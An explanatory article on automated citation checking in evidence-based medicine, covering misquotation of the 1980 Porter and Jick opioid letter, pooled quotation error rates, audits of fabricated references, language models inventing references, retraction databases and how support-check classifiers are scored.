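# Automated Citation Checking in Evidence-Based Medicine and the Human Review It Still Needs

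## What citations do in medicine and how they go wrong

Automated citation checking uses software to test the references in a scientific text, here a medical paper or a clinical guideline. An existence check tests whether the cited paper exists and whether its bibliographic details match. A support check tests whether that paper (the source) backs the sentence that cites it (the citing sentence). Both serve evidence-based medicine, which bases clinical decisions on the best available research together with clinical judgement and the patient's values. Much of what a doctor knows of that research comes from other people's accounts, which can be wrong.

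The best-known case began with a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980, titled "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, of Boston University Medical Center, reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients. Among the 11,882 who had received at least one narcotic, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, one of them major. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history. They did not report doses, length of treatment or a follow-up period, and their title did not specify that the patients were in hospital.

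Other writers later cited the letter to support a claim about a different group, outpatients who take opioids for months or years for chronic pain. Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, collected every citation of it up to March 2017, and two reviewers independently judged how each article portrayed it. They found 608 citing articles, with a sizeable increase after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. Eleven other letters that the journal printed at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. One author, quoted in a CBS News report on the analysis, described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no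 risk for addiction".

Neither percentage is strictly an error rate. A writer can cite the letter as evidence that addiction is rare and still report it correctly. The review *Opioid Consumption After Upper Extremity Surgery*, for example, reports the finding as addiction in 4 of 11,882 patients after narcotic use in hospital. The error is applying the finding to people whom Porter and Jick never studied.

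Researchers disagree about how much harm this did. Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by calming prescribers' fears. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, thought it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on care. Company records give some support to both views. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, searched an archive of documents disclosed in lawsuits and found 3,666 that cited at least one of 15 articles, including the 1980 letter, to support inaccurate claims about opioids. Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, gave its sales staff a template letter for answering doctors' worries about addiction, and the template misdescribed how long Porter and Jick's patients had taken the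 drugs. The misquotation therefore had an effect, but as part of a marketing campaign that used plenty of other material, and a count of citations cannot separate its effect from that of the rest of the campaign.

### From study to patient

Research reaches a patient in several steps. A study reports a result in one group of people. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and weighs them together. A clinical practice guideline, usually issued by a professional or public body, recommends how to care for patients with a given condition and cites reviews and studies in support. A doctor then reads the recommendation, or a summary of it, and decides with the patient what to do. At each step a writer restates the previous one in fewer words, and the citation is the reader's only way to trace a claim back to its source. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and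 Baethge (2015) call correct quotation a vital part of evidence-based communication because the reasoning has to be open to inspection.

Very little research reaches the reference works that clinicians consult while treating patients. *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* tracked which articles from a decade of research were cited in one such work, UpToDate. Neurology had the highest share of any specialty, with 2,057 of 85,843 journal articles (2.4%) cited. Practice guidelines were the type of article most likely to be cited, so an error in a guideline probably spreads further than the same error in an ordinary paper.

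Gupta and colleagues give an example of what a reader can find by checking a cited source. A clinicians' network published recommendations on opioid use disorder in homeless patients, and advised doctors to rule out "pseudoaddiction" before diagnosing the disorder. The term describes behaviour that looks like addiction but supposedly comes from undertreated pain. The reference was to a case report of a single patient, so a doctor who followed it would have seen how little evidence supported the advice. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, counted 224 articles that discussed the idea by 2014, and none had tested it empirically.

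### The kinds of error

Bibliographic errors are mistakes in the details of a reference, such as a misspelt author's name or a wrong volume or page number. Quotation errors are mismatches between the citing sentence and the source. In this literature, a "quotation" is any claim with a reference attached, whether or not it repeats the source's words. De Lacey, Record and Wade (1985) were probably the first to measure quotation errors in medical journals, in *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals*. They took the first issue of 1984 from six journals, drew 50 references at random from each, and compared them with the original papers, using outside experts for the specialised ones.

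De Lacey and colleagues found bibliographic errors in 24% of the references they checked. About a third of these, or 8% of all references, kept a reader from identifying the source straight away. Later studies found similar rates. Vargas-Origel, Gómez-Martínez and Vargas-Nieto (2001) found errors in 29.7% of references in four paediatric journals, though major ones in only 1% to 4%. Raja and Cooper, in *How accurate are the references in Emergency Medical Journal*, found errors in 19% of 2,561 references. Most of these errors do little damage. De Lacey and colleagues retell an exception, which began with an 1887 Czech paper whose title starts with "O uplavici", meaning "on dysentery". An abstracter mistook these words for the author's name, and the non-existent O. Uplavici remained in the literature for some fifty years. In 1910 an American indexer even gave him a doctorate. Language models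 can now make the opposite error, producing a plausible reference to a paper that does not exist.

De Lacey and colleagues found quotation errors in 15% of the references and graded them as trivial, slightly misleading or seriously misleading. Most later researchers have instead called an error major if the source does not support the claim and minor if the claim is only inexact. One error that De Lacey's team judged seriously misleading came from a letter writer who asserted that several studies had shown the immediate memory span to be intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. One of his two sources was a paper on rehabilitation after brain injury that did not mention such patients. A source can also contradict the claim. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, gives the example of researchers who wrote that their human subjects' blood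 lead levels were below those usually associated with kidney failure. They cited an experiment on rats in which the kidney failure had persisted after blood lead returned to normal.

The standard example of a minor error is a reference to "42 patients" where the source had "42 abscesses in 40 patients". Writers have made similar errors about Porter and Jick's letter, even when warning against its misuse. Rutgers' *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* reports two dependent patients where the letter has four, and counts four sentences where it has five. Other errors are harder to grade. *The opioid epidemic*, a review article on opioids and the blood–brain barrier, places the four addictions "after leaving the hospital", which makes a count of hospital records sound like a follow-up study.

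"Minor" is a judgement about wording, and a minor error can still matter in patient care. One author wrote that hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure, maintains blood flow to the placenta, a statement that De Lacey and colleagues classed as only slightly misleading. In the source, 10 mg increased the flow, but 20 mg decreased it once the mother's arterial pressure fell below a critical level. Another author reported that mortality from liver abscess had fallen to 8% with antibiotics and adequate drainage. That was true only of patients with a single abscess, and 71% of those with several had died despite the same treatment.

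A secondary quotation cites a paper for a finding that the paper itself took from another source. One author wrote that in the mid-1960s an estimated 6–9% of all preschool children poisoned themselves, and cited a 1965 paper. That paper had taken the figure from an earlier study of children aged one to four in a single urban population over twelve months in 1957–58. The author repeated the number but left out the place, the original period and the exact ages. Researchers disagree about whether to count such cases as errors. Mogull keeps them separate because the claim may be accurate even if the reference is to the wrong paper.

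### How often quotations are wrong

The best current estimate comes from Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*. They looked for every study of quotation errors in the medical literature, in any language, and found 46, which together examined 32,074 quotations. Pooling them gave an error rate of 16.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%, or about one quotation in six. The rate was 8.0% for major errors, 7.8% for minor ones and 5.3% for secondary quotations. (These do not add up to the total because not every study reported every type.)

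The quotations date from 1984 to 2022. The error rate shows no trend over that time, despite warnings and recommendations that began with de Lacey and colleagues' proposal that journals print a regular column headed "Misquotations".

Error rates vary widely between studies. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should be expected to fall, runs from 5% to 46%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular journal or specialty. Higher journal impact factors were only weakly associated with lower error rates (correlation −0.25). Some of the variation between studies probably reflects differences in how strictly the raters judged.

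Most of the 46 studies examined original research articles. Few examined clinical guidelines or similar documents, though one looked at mental health policy documents. The pooled rate therefore doesn't show whether guideline panels quote more carefully than other authors. There is also little evidence on the consequences of wrong quotations. Baethge and Jergas cite one earlier study, by Baethge alone, in which 21% of wrong quotations were rated as highly important to the message of the paper, 74% as of intermediate importance and 5% as negligible.

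In 2015 the same two researchers had put the error rate at 25.4%. The drop to 16.9% comes from a change of denominator, not from more accurate citation. Most of the older studies reported errors against the number of references checked, and authors often cite the same reference more than once. An article with 50 references, each cited 1.7 times on average (the 2015 figure), contains 85 quotations. If 12 of those are wrong, dividing by references gives an error rate of 24%, and dividing by quotations gives 14%.

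In 2017, Mogull recalculated the results of 15 studies per quotation, leaving out secondary quotations where he could, and got an error rate of 14.5%. In their new analysis, Baethge and Jergas made a similar correction to the 22 studies that reported only references, assuming 1.56 quotations per reference. Applying this correction to the 28 studies in their 2015 paper lowered the error rate from 25.4% to 17.0%.

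The correction may be too large. The corrected studies average 12.7% and the uncorrected ones 21.5%, which Baethge and Jergas take as a sign that their estimate is conservative. But multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 gives about 20%, so the correction alone could explain most of the difference if the raters in those studies looked at only one quotation per reference. In that case, the true rate could be nearer one in five than one in six. *Burden of proof* (Peoples, Østbye and Yan, 2023) gives a figure of "up to 25%" for the scientific literature in general, which is harder to defend, at least as an average for medicine.

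### How a checker reaches a verdict and how to score it

A checker is any software that performs an existence check or a support check and either flags a citation as suspect or passes it. For support checks, the software is usually a classifier or a language model. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and sorts new cases into a fixed set of classes. It takes in the citing sentence and a passage from the source, scores each class (say "supported", "contradicted" and "not enough information"), and returns the class with the highest score. The user can also have it flag every citation whose "supported" score is below a chosen threshold. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The user gives it an instruction, the citing sentence and the source text, and it writes an answer piece by piece.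 That answer includes the verdict and often a reason, which can sound convincing even when the verdict is wrong.

To score a checker, researchers compare its output with a reference standard, the labels that human readers gave to the same citations. Take an invented set of 100 citations, 16 of which contain a quotation error:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation error | 12 | 4 | 16 |
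| Sound citation | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 12 of 16 (75%). Precision is the share of flagged citations that are real errors, here 12 of 20 (60%). Specificity is the share of sound citations that the checker passes, here 76 of 84 (90%). Low recall means more errors reach print, and low precision means editors lose more time on false alarms.

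The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. It stays low if either precision or recall is low. The F1 score for the sound citations, counting "passed" as the positive result, is 0.93. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.80, and weights the rare and common classes equally.

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. The checker and the human readers agree on 88 of the 100 citations. The readers call 16% of the citations wrong and the checker flags 20%, so two raters assigning verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on about 70%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance, which here is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or 0.59. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the seven studies in Baethge and Jergas's review that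 reported kappa, human raters averaged 0.73 with each other, so the reference standard is itself somewhat uncertain.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is misleading when errors are rare. A program that passed every citation in the table would be right 84% of the time, but its recall and kappa would be zero. Precision depends on how common errors are. If only 4 of 100 citations were wrong, the same checker, with the same recall and specificity, would catch 3 of them and raise about 9 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 60% to 25%. Because error rates vary so much across the medical literature, a precision figure from one set of papers does not apply to another.

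## Checking that the cited paper exists and has not been retracted

An existence check compares a reference with the records in bibliographic databases. The main ones in medicine are PubMed, run by the US National Library of Medicine, and Crossref, which registers digital object identifiers (DOIs), the permanent codes that publishers assign to papers. The comparison needs no medical judgement, so software can do most of it. Most of the work is distinguishing fabricated references, which are rare in print, from real ones that fail to match their records for many harmless reasons.

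### The steps of an existence check

The software first parses the reference, splitting it into authors, title, journal, year and identifier. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that applies fixed rules to common citation formats and uses a language model only when the rules fail to find the main fields.

It then looks up the DOI or PubMed number and fetches the record. A failed lookup is a warning sign, but a successful one is only weak evidence that the cited paper exists. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a test of GPT-4o on mental health topics, the model supplied DOIs for 33 papers that did not exist, and 21 of those DOIs led to unrelated articles. References to real papers can also have wrong identifiers. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on orthopaedic guideline recommendations,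 37% of 2,736 references had a wrong PubMed number, but only 7% were fabricated.

For this reason the checker also compares the title and authors with the record. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, computed a similarity score between the two titles, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A score of at least 0.90 out of 1 made the paper a candidate, and a person then checked every candidate in case it was a different paper with a similar title. Khajavi and colleagues use a language model to score the match from 0 to 10, based on the record it is given and not its memory. Two thresholds divide the references into correct references, real papers with wrong details, and references with no matching paper. If an identifier leads to a real paper with a quite different title, a second model reviews the case.

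If a reference still has no match, the next step is to search other databases, because no single database is complete. Khajavi and colleagues search Crossref, then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex (two broad indexes of scholarly work), and finally the web. Topaz and colleagues searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and found 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature through OpenAlex.

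A person should check the remaining citations, since some will have innocent explanations. The author may have abbreviated or reworded the title, or the source may be a report that no database indexes. People find these cases hard too. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers independently classified the models' citations and agreed on 81% of them (kappa 0.70). They settled the rest by searching PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and the Chinese database CNKI in turn. Many citations were too vague to check. Of the 40 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 only mentioned a guideline, with no bibliographic details.

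Khajavi and colleagues' checker classified 88.9% of its test references correctly, with a macro F1 of 0.887. The best language model without their lookup steps scored 5.8 points lower on macro F1. The test references came from physics, 85% of them led to a preprint server, and the researchers used a language model to generate the errors. A third of the references were fabricated. That share is thousands of times smaller in published medical papers, so if the same checker were used on them, most of its alarms would be false.

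### Fabricated references in published papers

Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University checked whether the references in medical papers exist and reported the results in a research letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They used the papers that appeared in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a full-text archive, between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), these 2,471,758 papers contained 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number and left out the other 23%.

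CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The software fetched the record for each reference's number, compared the two, filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for any references that still did not match. It recorded a reference error if it found the paper under another number, and classified the reference as fabricated if it found nothing. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the team used AI to separate fabrications from "formatting discrepancies such as informally abbreviated titles".

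The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, with a precision of 91%. If that precision applies to the final list, about 360 of the 4,046 are false alarms, or roughly four for every million references verified. Even a checker with a specificity of 99.9% would have raised about 97,000 false alarms on the same material, far more than the number of real cases.

The team did not measure recall, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The audit's design probably led it to undercount fabricated citations. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could include it only if it was cited with another paper's number. Invented papers cited without a number were among the 23% left out.

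The results include two measures that are easy to confuse, the share of papers affected and the number of fabricated references:

| | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | about 4 | 51.3 (fourth quarter) | 56.9 |

The "12-fold" rise described in most news reports is the increase in fabricated references from 2023 to the end of 2025. The share of papers with any fabricated references rose about tenfold from 2023 to early 2026. By then it was one in 277 (about 36 in 10,000), and affected papers had 1.6 fabricated references on average. Over the whole period, 91% of affected papers had one or two, and 246 papers had three or more. In one paper on techniques of urinary diversion, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and all 18 were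 on the paper's narrow surgical topic and attributed to real urologists.

Review articles, which guideline panels rely on, had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers. CIDRAP gives the rates as 16.7 and 10.6 per 10,000 papers without saying whether they are for affected papers or fabricated references. They must be for affected papers, since the whole audit found 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000.

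The audit could not determine the cause. Topaz's team links the steepest rise, which began in mid-2024, to language models that became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, plus a publication delay of 100 to 200 days. The timing fits only loosely, because the same delay counted from late 2022 ends in mid-2023. The team also mentions changes in journal indexing and the activity of paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts. In one surgical journal, two authors were central to 11 papers in 2025 that together contained 15 fabricated references. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

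Fabrication is still far less common than misquotation. The audit found about 1 fabricated reference in 24,000, while Baethge and Jergas's review found a major error in about 1 quotation in 12. The ratio of these rates means little, because the audit counted references in recent open-access papers and the review counted quotations from nearly four decades. Fabrication also rose steeply over the period audited. At about 39 verified references per paper, the rate for early 2026 was about 1 reference in 7,000. None of these differences is nearly large enough to account for the gap between fabrication and misquotation. An editor who checks only that cited papers exist will miss most of the serious citation errors.

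The case for still checking that a cited paper exists is that the check takes little effort and a fabricated reference is worse than most other errors. As *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* argues, a doctor should give no weight to a study that doesn't exist, whereas a misspelt author's name doesn't change how much weight a study deserves.

### References written by language models

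After the audit, Topaz and colleagues tested where such references might come from. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and removed one reference from each. They had previously identified the removed reference as fabricated in 50 passages, and it was real in the other 19. They then asked 26 language models without web search to supply the complete reference with a PubMed number or DOI. The models came from eight developers and were released between March 2023 and May 2026.

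Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find in any of four databases. Another 12.0% gave a real title but no identifier that led to it, and 30.9% gave a real title and a working identifier. The model declined to answer in the remaining 1.7%. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field. The five models released in 2026 did better. The team could not find the paper named in 35.3% of their responses, and 31.8% were correct in every field.

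Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests. Of the references it supplied, 21.3% were fabricated. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, had the highest rate, 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 most often got every field correct, but did so in only 54.6% of its responses.

Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. The model typically named the first author correctly and invented the others, so a checker that compares only the first author would miss these errors.

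Other tests have found lower rates, which vary widely by topic. In the mental health study, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. In neurocritical care, GPT fabricated 27% of its references and Grok fabricated 50%. These rates don't predict how often published papers contain fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of writing with a language model, but the audit detected fabricated references in only about 1 paper in 458 that year. Most authors who write with a model presumably take their references from elsewhere or check them.

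Tools that look up papers before they write an answer largely avoid fabricated citations. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence, a clinical tool of this kind, 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Reviewers in the hypospadias study could also verify all 47 of the tool's citations. Lotan and colleagues did not assess whether the references supported the answers, so their result doesn't measure clinical accuracy.

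### A real paper behind an unsupported claim

A cited paper can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for, as Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in an experiment in *Med-V1*. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions under seven sets of instructions for citing sources. They looked up each cited paper in PubMed and used their own model, Med-V1, to judge from the title and abstract whether it supported the claim.

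When GPT-4o and GPT-5 were told to cite PubMed numbers directly, every number led to a paper, but 96.3% of GPT-4o's claims and 85.7% of GPT-5's were not supported by the cited paper. For one claim about emollients (skin moisturisers), GPT-5 cited an article about laparoscopic imaging. PubMed assigns its numbers in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to some paper. A checker given only a number has no title or authors to compare, and that comparison is the one step that would have exposed the mismatch.

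Asking for full references instead of bare numbers helped only in part. Across five standard citation styles, 45% to 83% of the references led to a PubMed record, and among those, Med-V1 still classified 43% to 56% of the claims as unsupported. These unsupported rates are rough, because Med-V1 was right on about 75% of the labelled cases from the same set of questions and did not have access to the full papers. However, its errors are unlikely to explain the difference between bare numbers and full references, since it judged both.

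### Retracted papers

A paper can exist and match its record but no longer count as sound evidence, because the journal has retracted it. A retraction is a formal notice from the editors that the findings are unreliable. The paper normally stays online with a label, and people go on citing it. *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* describes how authors reuse copies they downloaded earlier, cite from old reference-manager libraries, or copy entries from other bibliographies. In biomedicine, more than 94% of citations made after a retraction give no sign that the citing author knew of it.

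Clinical guidelines also cite retracted papers. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer compared the reference lists of 20,553 guidelines with 63,047 retractions. They found 179 guidelines that cited a paper within five years after its retraction and 107 that cited one more than five years after. They also give a total of 487 guidelines, but their abstract is inconsistent about whether this includes papers retracted only after the guidelines cited them. In a random sample of 42 citations, none acknowledged the retraction and only two expressed any doubt about the study. Most served as background or supported a claim or recommendation.

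In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how much retracted trials affect the results of meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. They identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of them in a meta-analysis. They were able to reproduce the published results of 3,902 meta-analyses from the original data, and then recalculated them without the retracted trials.

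Among meta-analyses that included a retracted trial, the direction of the pooled effect changed in 8.4%, its statistical significance in 16.0%, and both in 3.9%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. Meta-analyses of few trials were the most fragile.

One of their examples is a 2006 review of drugs against nausea after surgery. With 19 trials, patients on droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea than those on granisetron (relative risk 1.36, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.77). Only three trials remained after the retracted ones were removed, and they showed no clear difference (relative risk 0.94, 0.67 to 1.33). Journals had also since retracted all eight trials that the review used to compare dizziness on droperidol and placebo, so no evidence remained for that comparison.

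Xu and colleagues found 68 reviews with substantially changed results, and 157 guideline documents that used evidence from them. Using that evidence did not necessarily make a guideline's recommendations wrong. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery cited the 2006 review but did not use its comparison of droperidol and granisetron. A 2019 infertility guideline advised against aromatase inhibitors, the class of drug that includes letrozole, because they offered no benefit over clomiphene. Without the retracted trial, a review used by the guideline showed slightly more dominant follicles with letrozole, but more follicles do not necessarily lead to more pregnancies, so the advice may still be right. The researchers probably missed some affected guidelines, however, because they searched only for those in English and did not count those that cited a retracted trial directly.

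### Errors in retraction databases

A retraction check looks up each reference in a database of retractions, so it misses any retraction the database has not recorded, and some databases miss many. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article*, a comparison from 2021, found that PubMed had labelled all 150 retracted papers in its sample. Scopus had labelled 73 of the 146 it held, Web of Science 82 of 138, and the nursing database CINAHL none of 23. Publishers' own sites also miss some retractions. According to *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, they left more than 10% of retracted references and more than 20% of the full texts without a label.

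Databases can also mark papers as retracted when they never were. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2024), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, traced one such error to a single field in OpenAlex. Crossref's records distinguished retractions from corrections and from expressions of concern, in which editors warn of possible problems. OpenAlex reduced all of these to a true-or-false field for retraction, so any update to a paper marked it as retracted. The error affected the widely cited article by Corman and colleagues that introduced a laboratory test for the COVID-19 virus. The journal had corrected that article but never retracted it. OpenAlex fixed about 2,300 records after Hauschke and Nazarovets reported the problem in March 2024, but by then the error had been in its data for three months and had spread to other services that reuse the data. In their own sample, Besançon and colleagues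 could find no retraction notice for four references marked as retracted.

When a citation matches a database entry, a person should therefore read the notice itself and decide whether the citation is a problem, because an author may cite a retracted paper to criticise it or to explain why a review left it out. The reason for the retraction is a weak guide to how much harm the paper did. In Xu and colleagues' study, 29% of the retracted trials had no recorded problem with their data, but removing these trials changed the pooled results about as often as removing the others.

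### Checking again after publication

Of the 847 systematic reviews in Xu and colleagues' study, 324 (38%) were published after at least one of the trials they included had been retracted. A check just before publication could have caught most of those. The other 523 were published before any of their included trials had been retracted, so a check would have found no notice. Half of the retracted trials stayed in the literature for more than 21 months before retraction, and a quarter for more than seven years. Guidelines and reviews often remain in use for longer than that.

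*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. Software can compare a stored reference list with new retraction notices every week at almost no cost, and reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote already use retraction data to warn their users. Someone still has to rerun the analysis and reconsider the recommendation, and may have to do so more than once. Xu and colleagues found Cochrane reviews that were updated to remove retracted trials but still included others that journals later retracted.

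## Judging whether the source supports the sentence

The support check follows the existence check and usually has three stages. The checker identifies the claim that the reference is meant to support, retrieves the relevant passages from the source, and judges whether they support the claim. A mistake in either of the first two stages can lead to a wrong verdict, even if the checker is good at comparing texts.

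### One sentence through the three stages

One example is the sentence "Hydralazine lowers blood pressure in pregnancy (1) and maintains blood flow to the placenta (2)." The second claim is a real one from de Lacey and colleagues' study, and it held at a dose of 10 mg but not always at 20 mg. The first claim and its source, a trial that measured only blood pressure, are made up for this example.

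The checker first has to match reference 1 to the claim about blood pressure and reference 2 to the claim about the placenta. If it compares the whole sentence with the invented trial, it will find nothing about the placenta and may flag a sound citation. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, describe a tool for peer reviewers in which a language model identifies the exact words each reference covers. In a test on eight manuscripts, the tool got this right for 86% of citations. Reviewers who tried it noticed that some of the claims it assigned to references included unrelated sentences from earlier in the text. The task is harder when an author puts both reference numbers at the end of the sentence, because the wording then doesn't show which paper goes with which half.

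The next step is retrieval, which often has two stages. A keyword method such as BM25 scores every sentence of the source by the words it shares with the claim, giving rare words more weight. A second model, the reranker, then compares the claim with each of the top-scoring sentences and ranks them by relevance. A sentence reporting that 20 mg reduced "uteroplacental perfusion" would share almost no words with the claim about the placenta, so the keyword search could miss it. If the search finds only the 10 mg result, the checker will pass the citation, and that verdict will be correct for the evidence retrieved.

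Even with both results available, a checker with only two verdicts must either flag or pass a citation for a claim that holds at one dose and fails at another. RefVerifier has a third verdict, "partially supported", which leaves that decision to whoever reads it.

### The first measurements on medical papers

In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) measured all three stages on real citations. They chose 100 highly cited articles with free full text. Five life-science students labelled 3,063 citations of these articles, marking the claim, the relevant sentences in the source and the type of error, if any.

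The students found errors in 39% of the citations, 18% major and 21% minor. That is more than twice the pooled rate in Baethge and Jergas's review, partly because Sarol and colleagues added a category for references placed so ambiguously that a reader cannot tell what they are meant to support. This category accounted for 14% of all citations, and without it the error rate would be 26%. The labels are also uncertain, since pairs of students agreed on them with a kappa of only 0.31, even after practice.

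In the first stage, software that took the citing sentence as the claim captured 90% of the sentences the students had marked, and a model trained to find the rest did no better. But Sarol and colleagues scored this stage by whole sentences, so the result doesn't show whether software can separate the two halves of the hydralazine sentence.

Retrieval lost much more. BM25 picked 60 sentences from each source, and a reranker sorted them. The top 20 contained 53% of the sentences the students marked as relevant, and the top five contained 28%.

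For the verdict, the team used three labels: accurate, inaccurate and irrelevant (meaning that the source has nothing on the subject). They trained MultiVerS, an existing classifier for scientific claims, on part of the corpus. In February 2024 they also tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, giving each one instructions and four worked examples. The F1 scores were:

| Checker and evidence | Accurate | Inaccurate | Irrelevant | Macro F1 |
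|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiVerS, top 20 sentences | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| MultiVerS, sentences marked by students | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5, top 5 sentences | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, top 5 sentences | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

GPT-4 recognised 90% of the accurate citations but very few of the inaccurate ones. MultiVerS scored 0.43 on inaccurate citations when it also had only five sentences of evidence, so the short evidence does not explain GPT-4's result. Training probably mattered more, because MultiVerS had learned from the corpus's labelled errors, while GPT-4 had seen only two examples of an inaccurate citation. GPT-4 still gave more correct verdicts overall, 65% against 59% for MultiVerS. Neither figure is impressive, since accepting every citation would have been correct about 63% of the time if the test citations had the same mix of labels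 as the whole corpus.

Better retrieval would help. The best MultiVerS model was right in 63% of cases when the search found at least one of the marked sentences, and in 51% when it found none. When the classifier received the marked sentences directly, its macro F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.75. Most of this gain came from irrelevant citations, and some of it is probably artificial. The students had marked no sentences for these citations, so the classifier could identify them from the empty passage. For inaccurate citations, the F1 score rose only from 0.43 to 0.52, so the classifier often misjudged them even when given the right sentences.

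### Equal accuracy with different errors

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature* (2025), Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu tested newer models on the same corpus. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they tried Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. In one method, the model received the paragraph containing the citation and the whole source. In the other, software extracted the citing sentence, retrieved 50 sentences from the source and reranked them, and the model judged the citation from the top five.

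Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with an accuracy of 69% whether it used the whole article or stepwise retrieval. But it caught 55 of the 220 errors (25%) with the whole article and 113 (51%) with stepwise retrieval.

If a checker catches 58 more errors and its accuracy stays the same, it must also have flagged about 58 more sound citations. The other measures depend on the size of the test set. In the 2024 tests, which treated secondary quotations as accurate, errors made up about 37% of the corpus. At that rate, 220 errors would mean about 600 test citations, and the two methods would compare roughly as follows:

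| | Whole article at once | Stepwise retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 220 | 55 | 113 |
| Sound citations flagged, of about 380 | about 20 | about 80 |
| Recall | 25% | 51% |
| Precision | about 70% | about 60% |
| Specificity | about 95% | about 80% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 69% |

An editor with little time to check false alarms might prefer the first method, while one who most wants to keep errors out of print would choose the second. Accuracy doesn't help them choose, because it counts missed errors and false alarms equally.

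The reason the methods differ is less clear. A model that reads a whole article can nearly always find something that resembles the claim. A model given only five sentences will often lack the passage that supports the claim, so it judges more citations to be wrong, including sound ones. That would explain why it caught more errors and also raised more false alarms.

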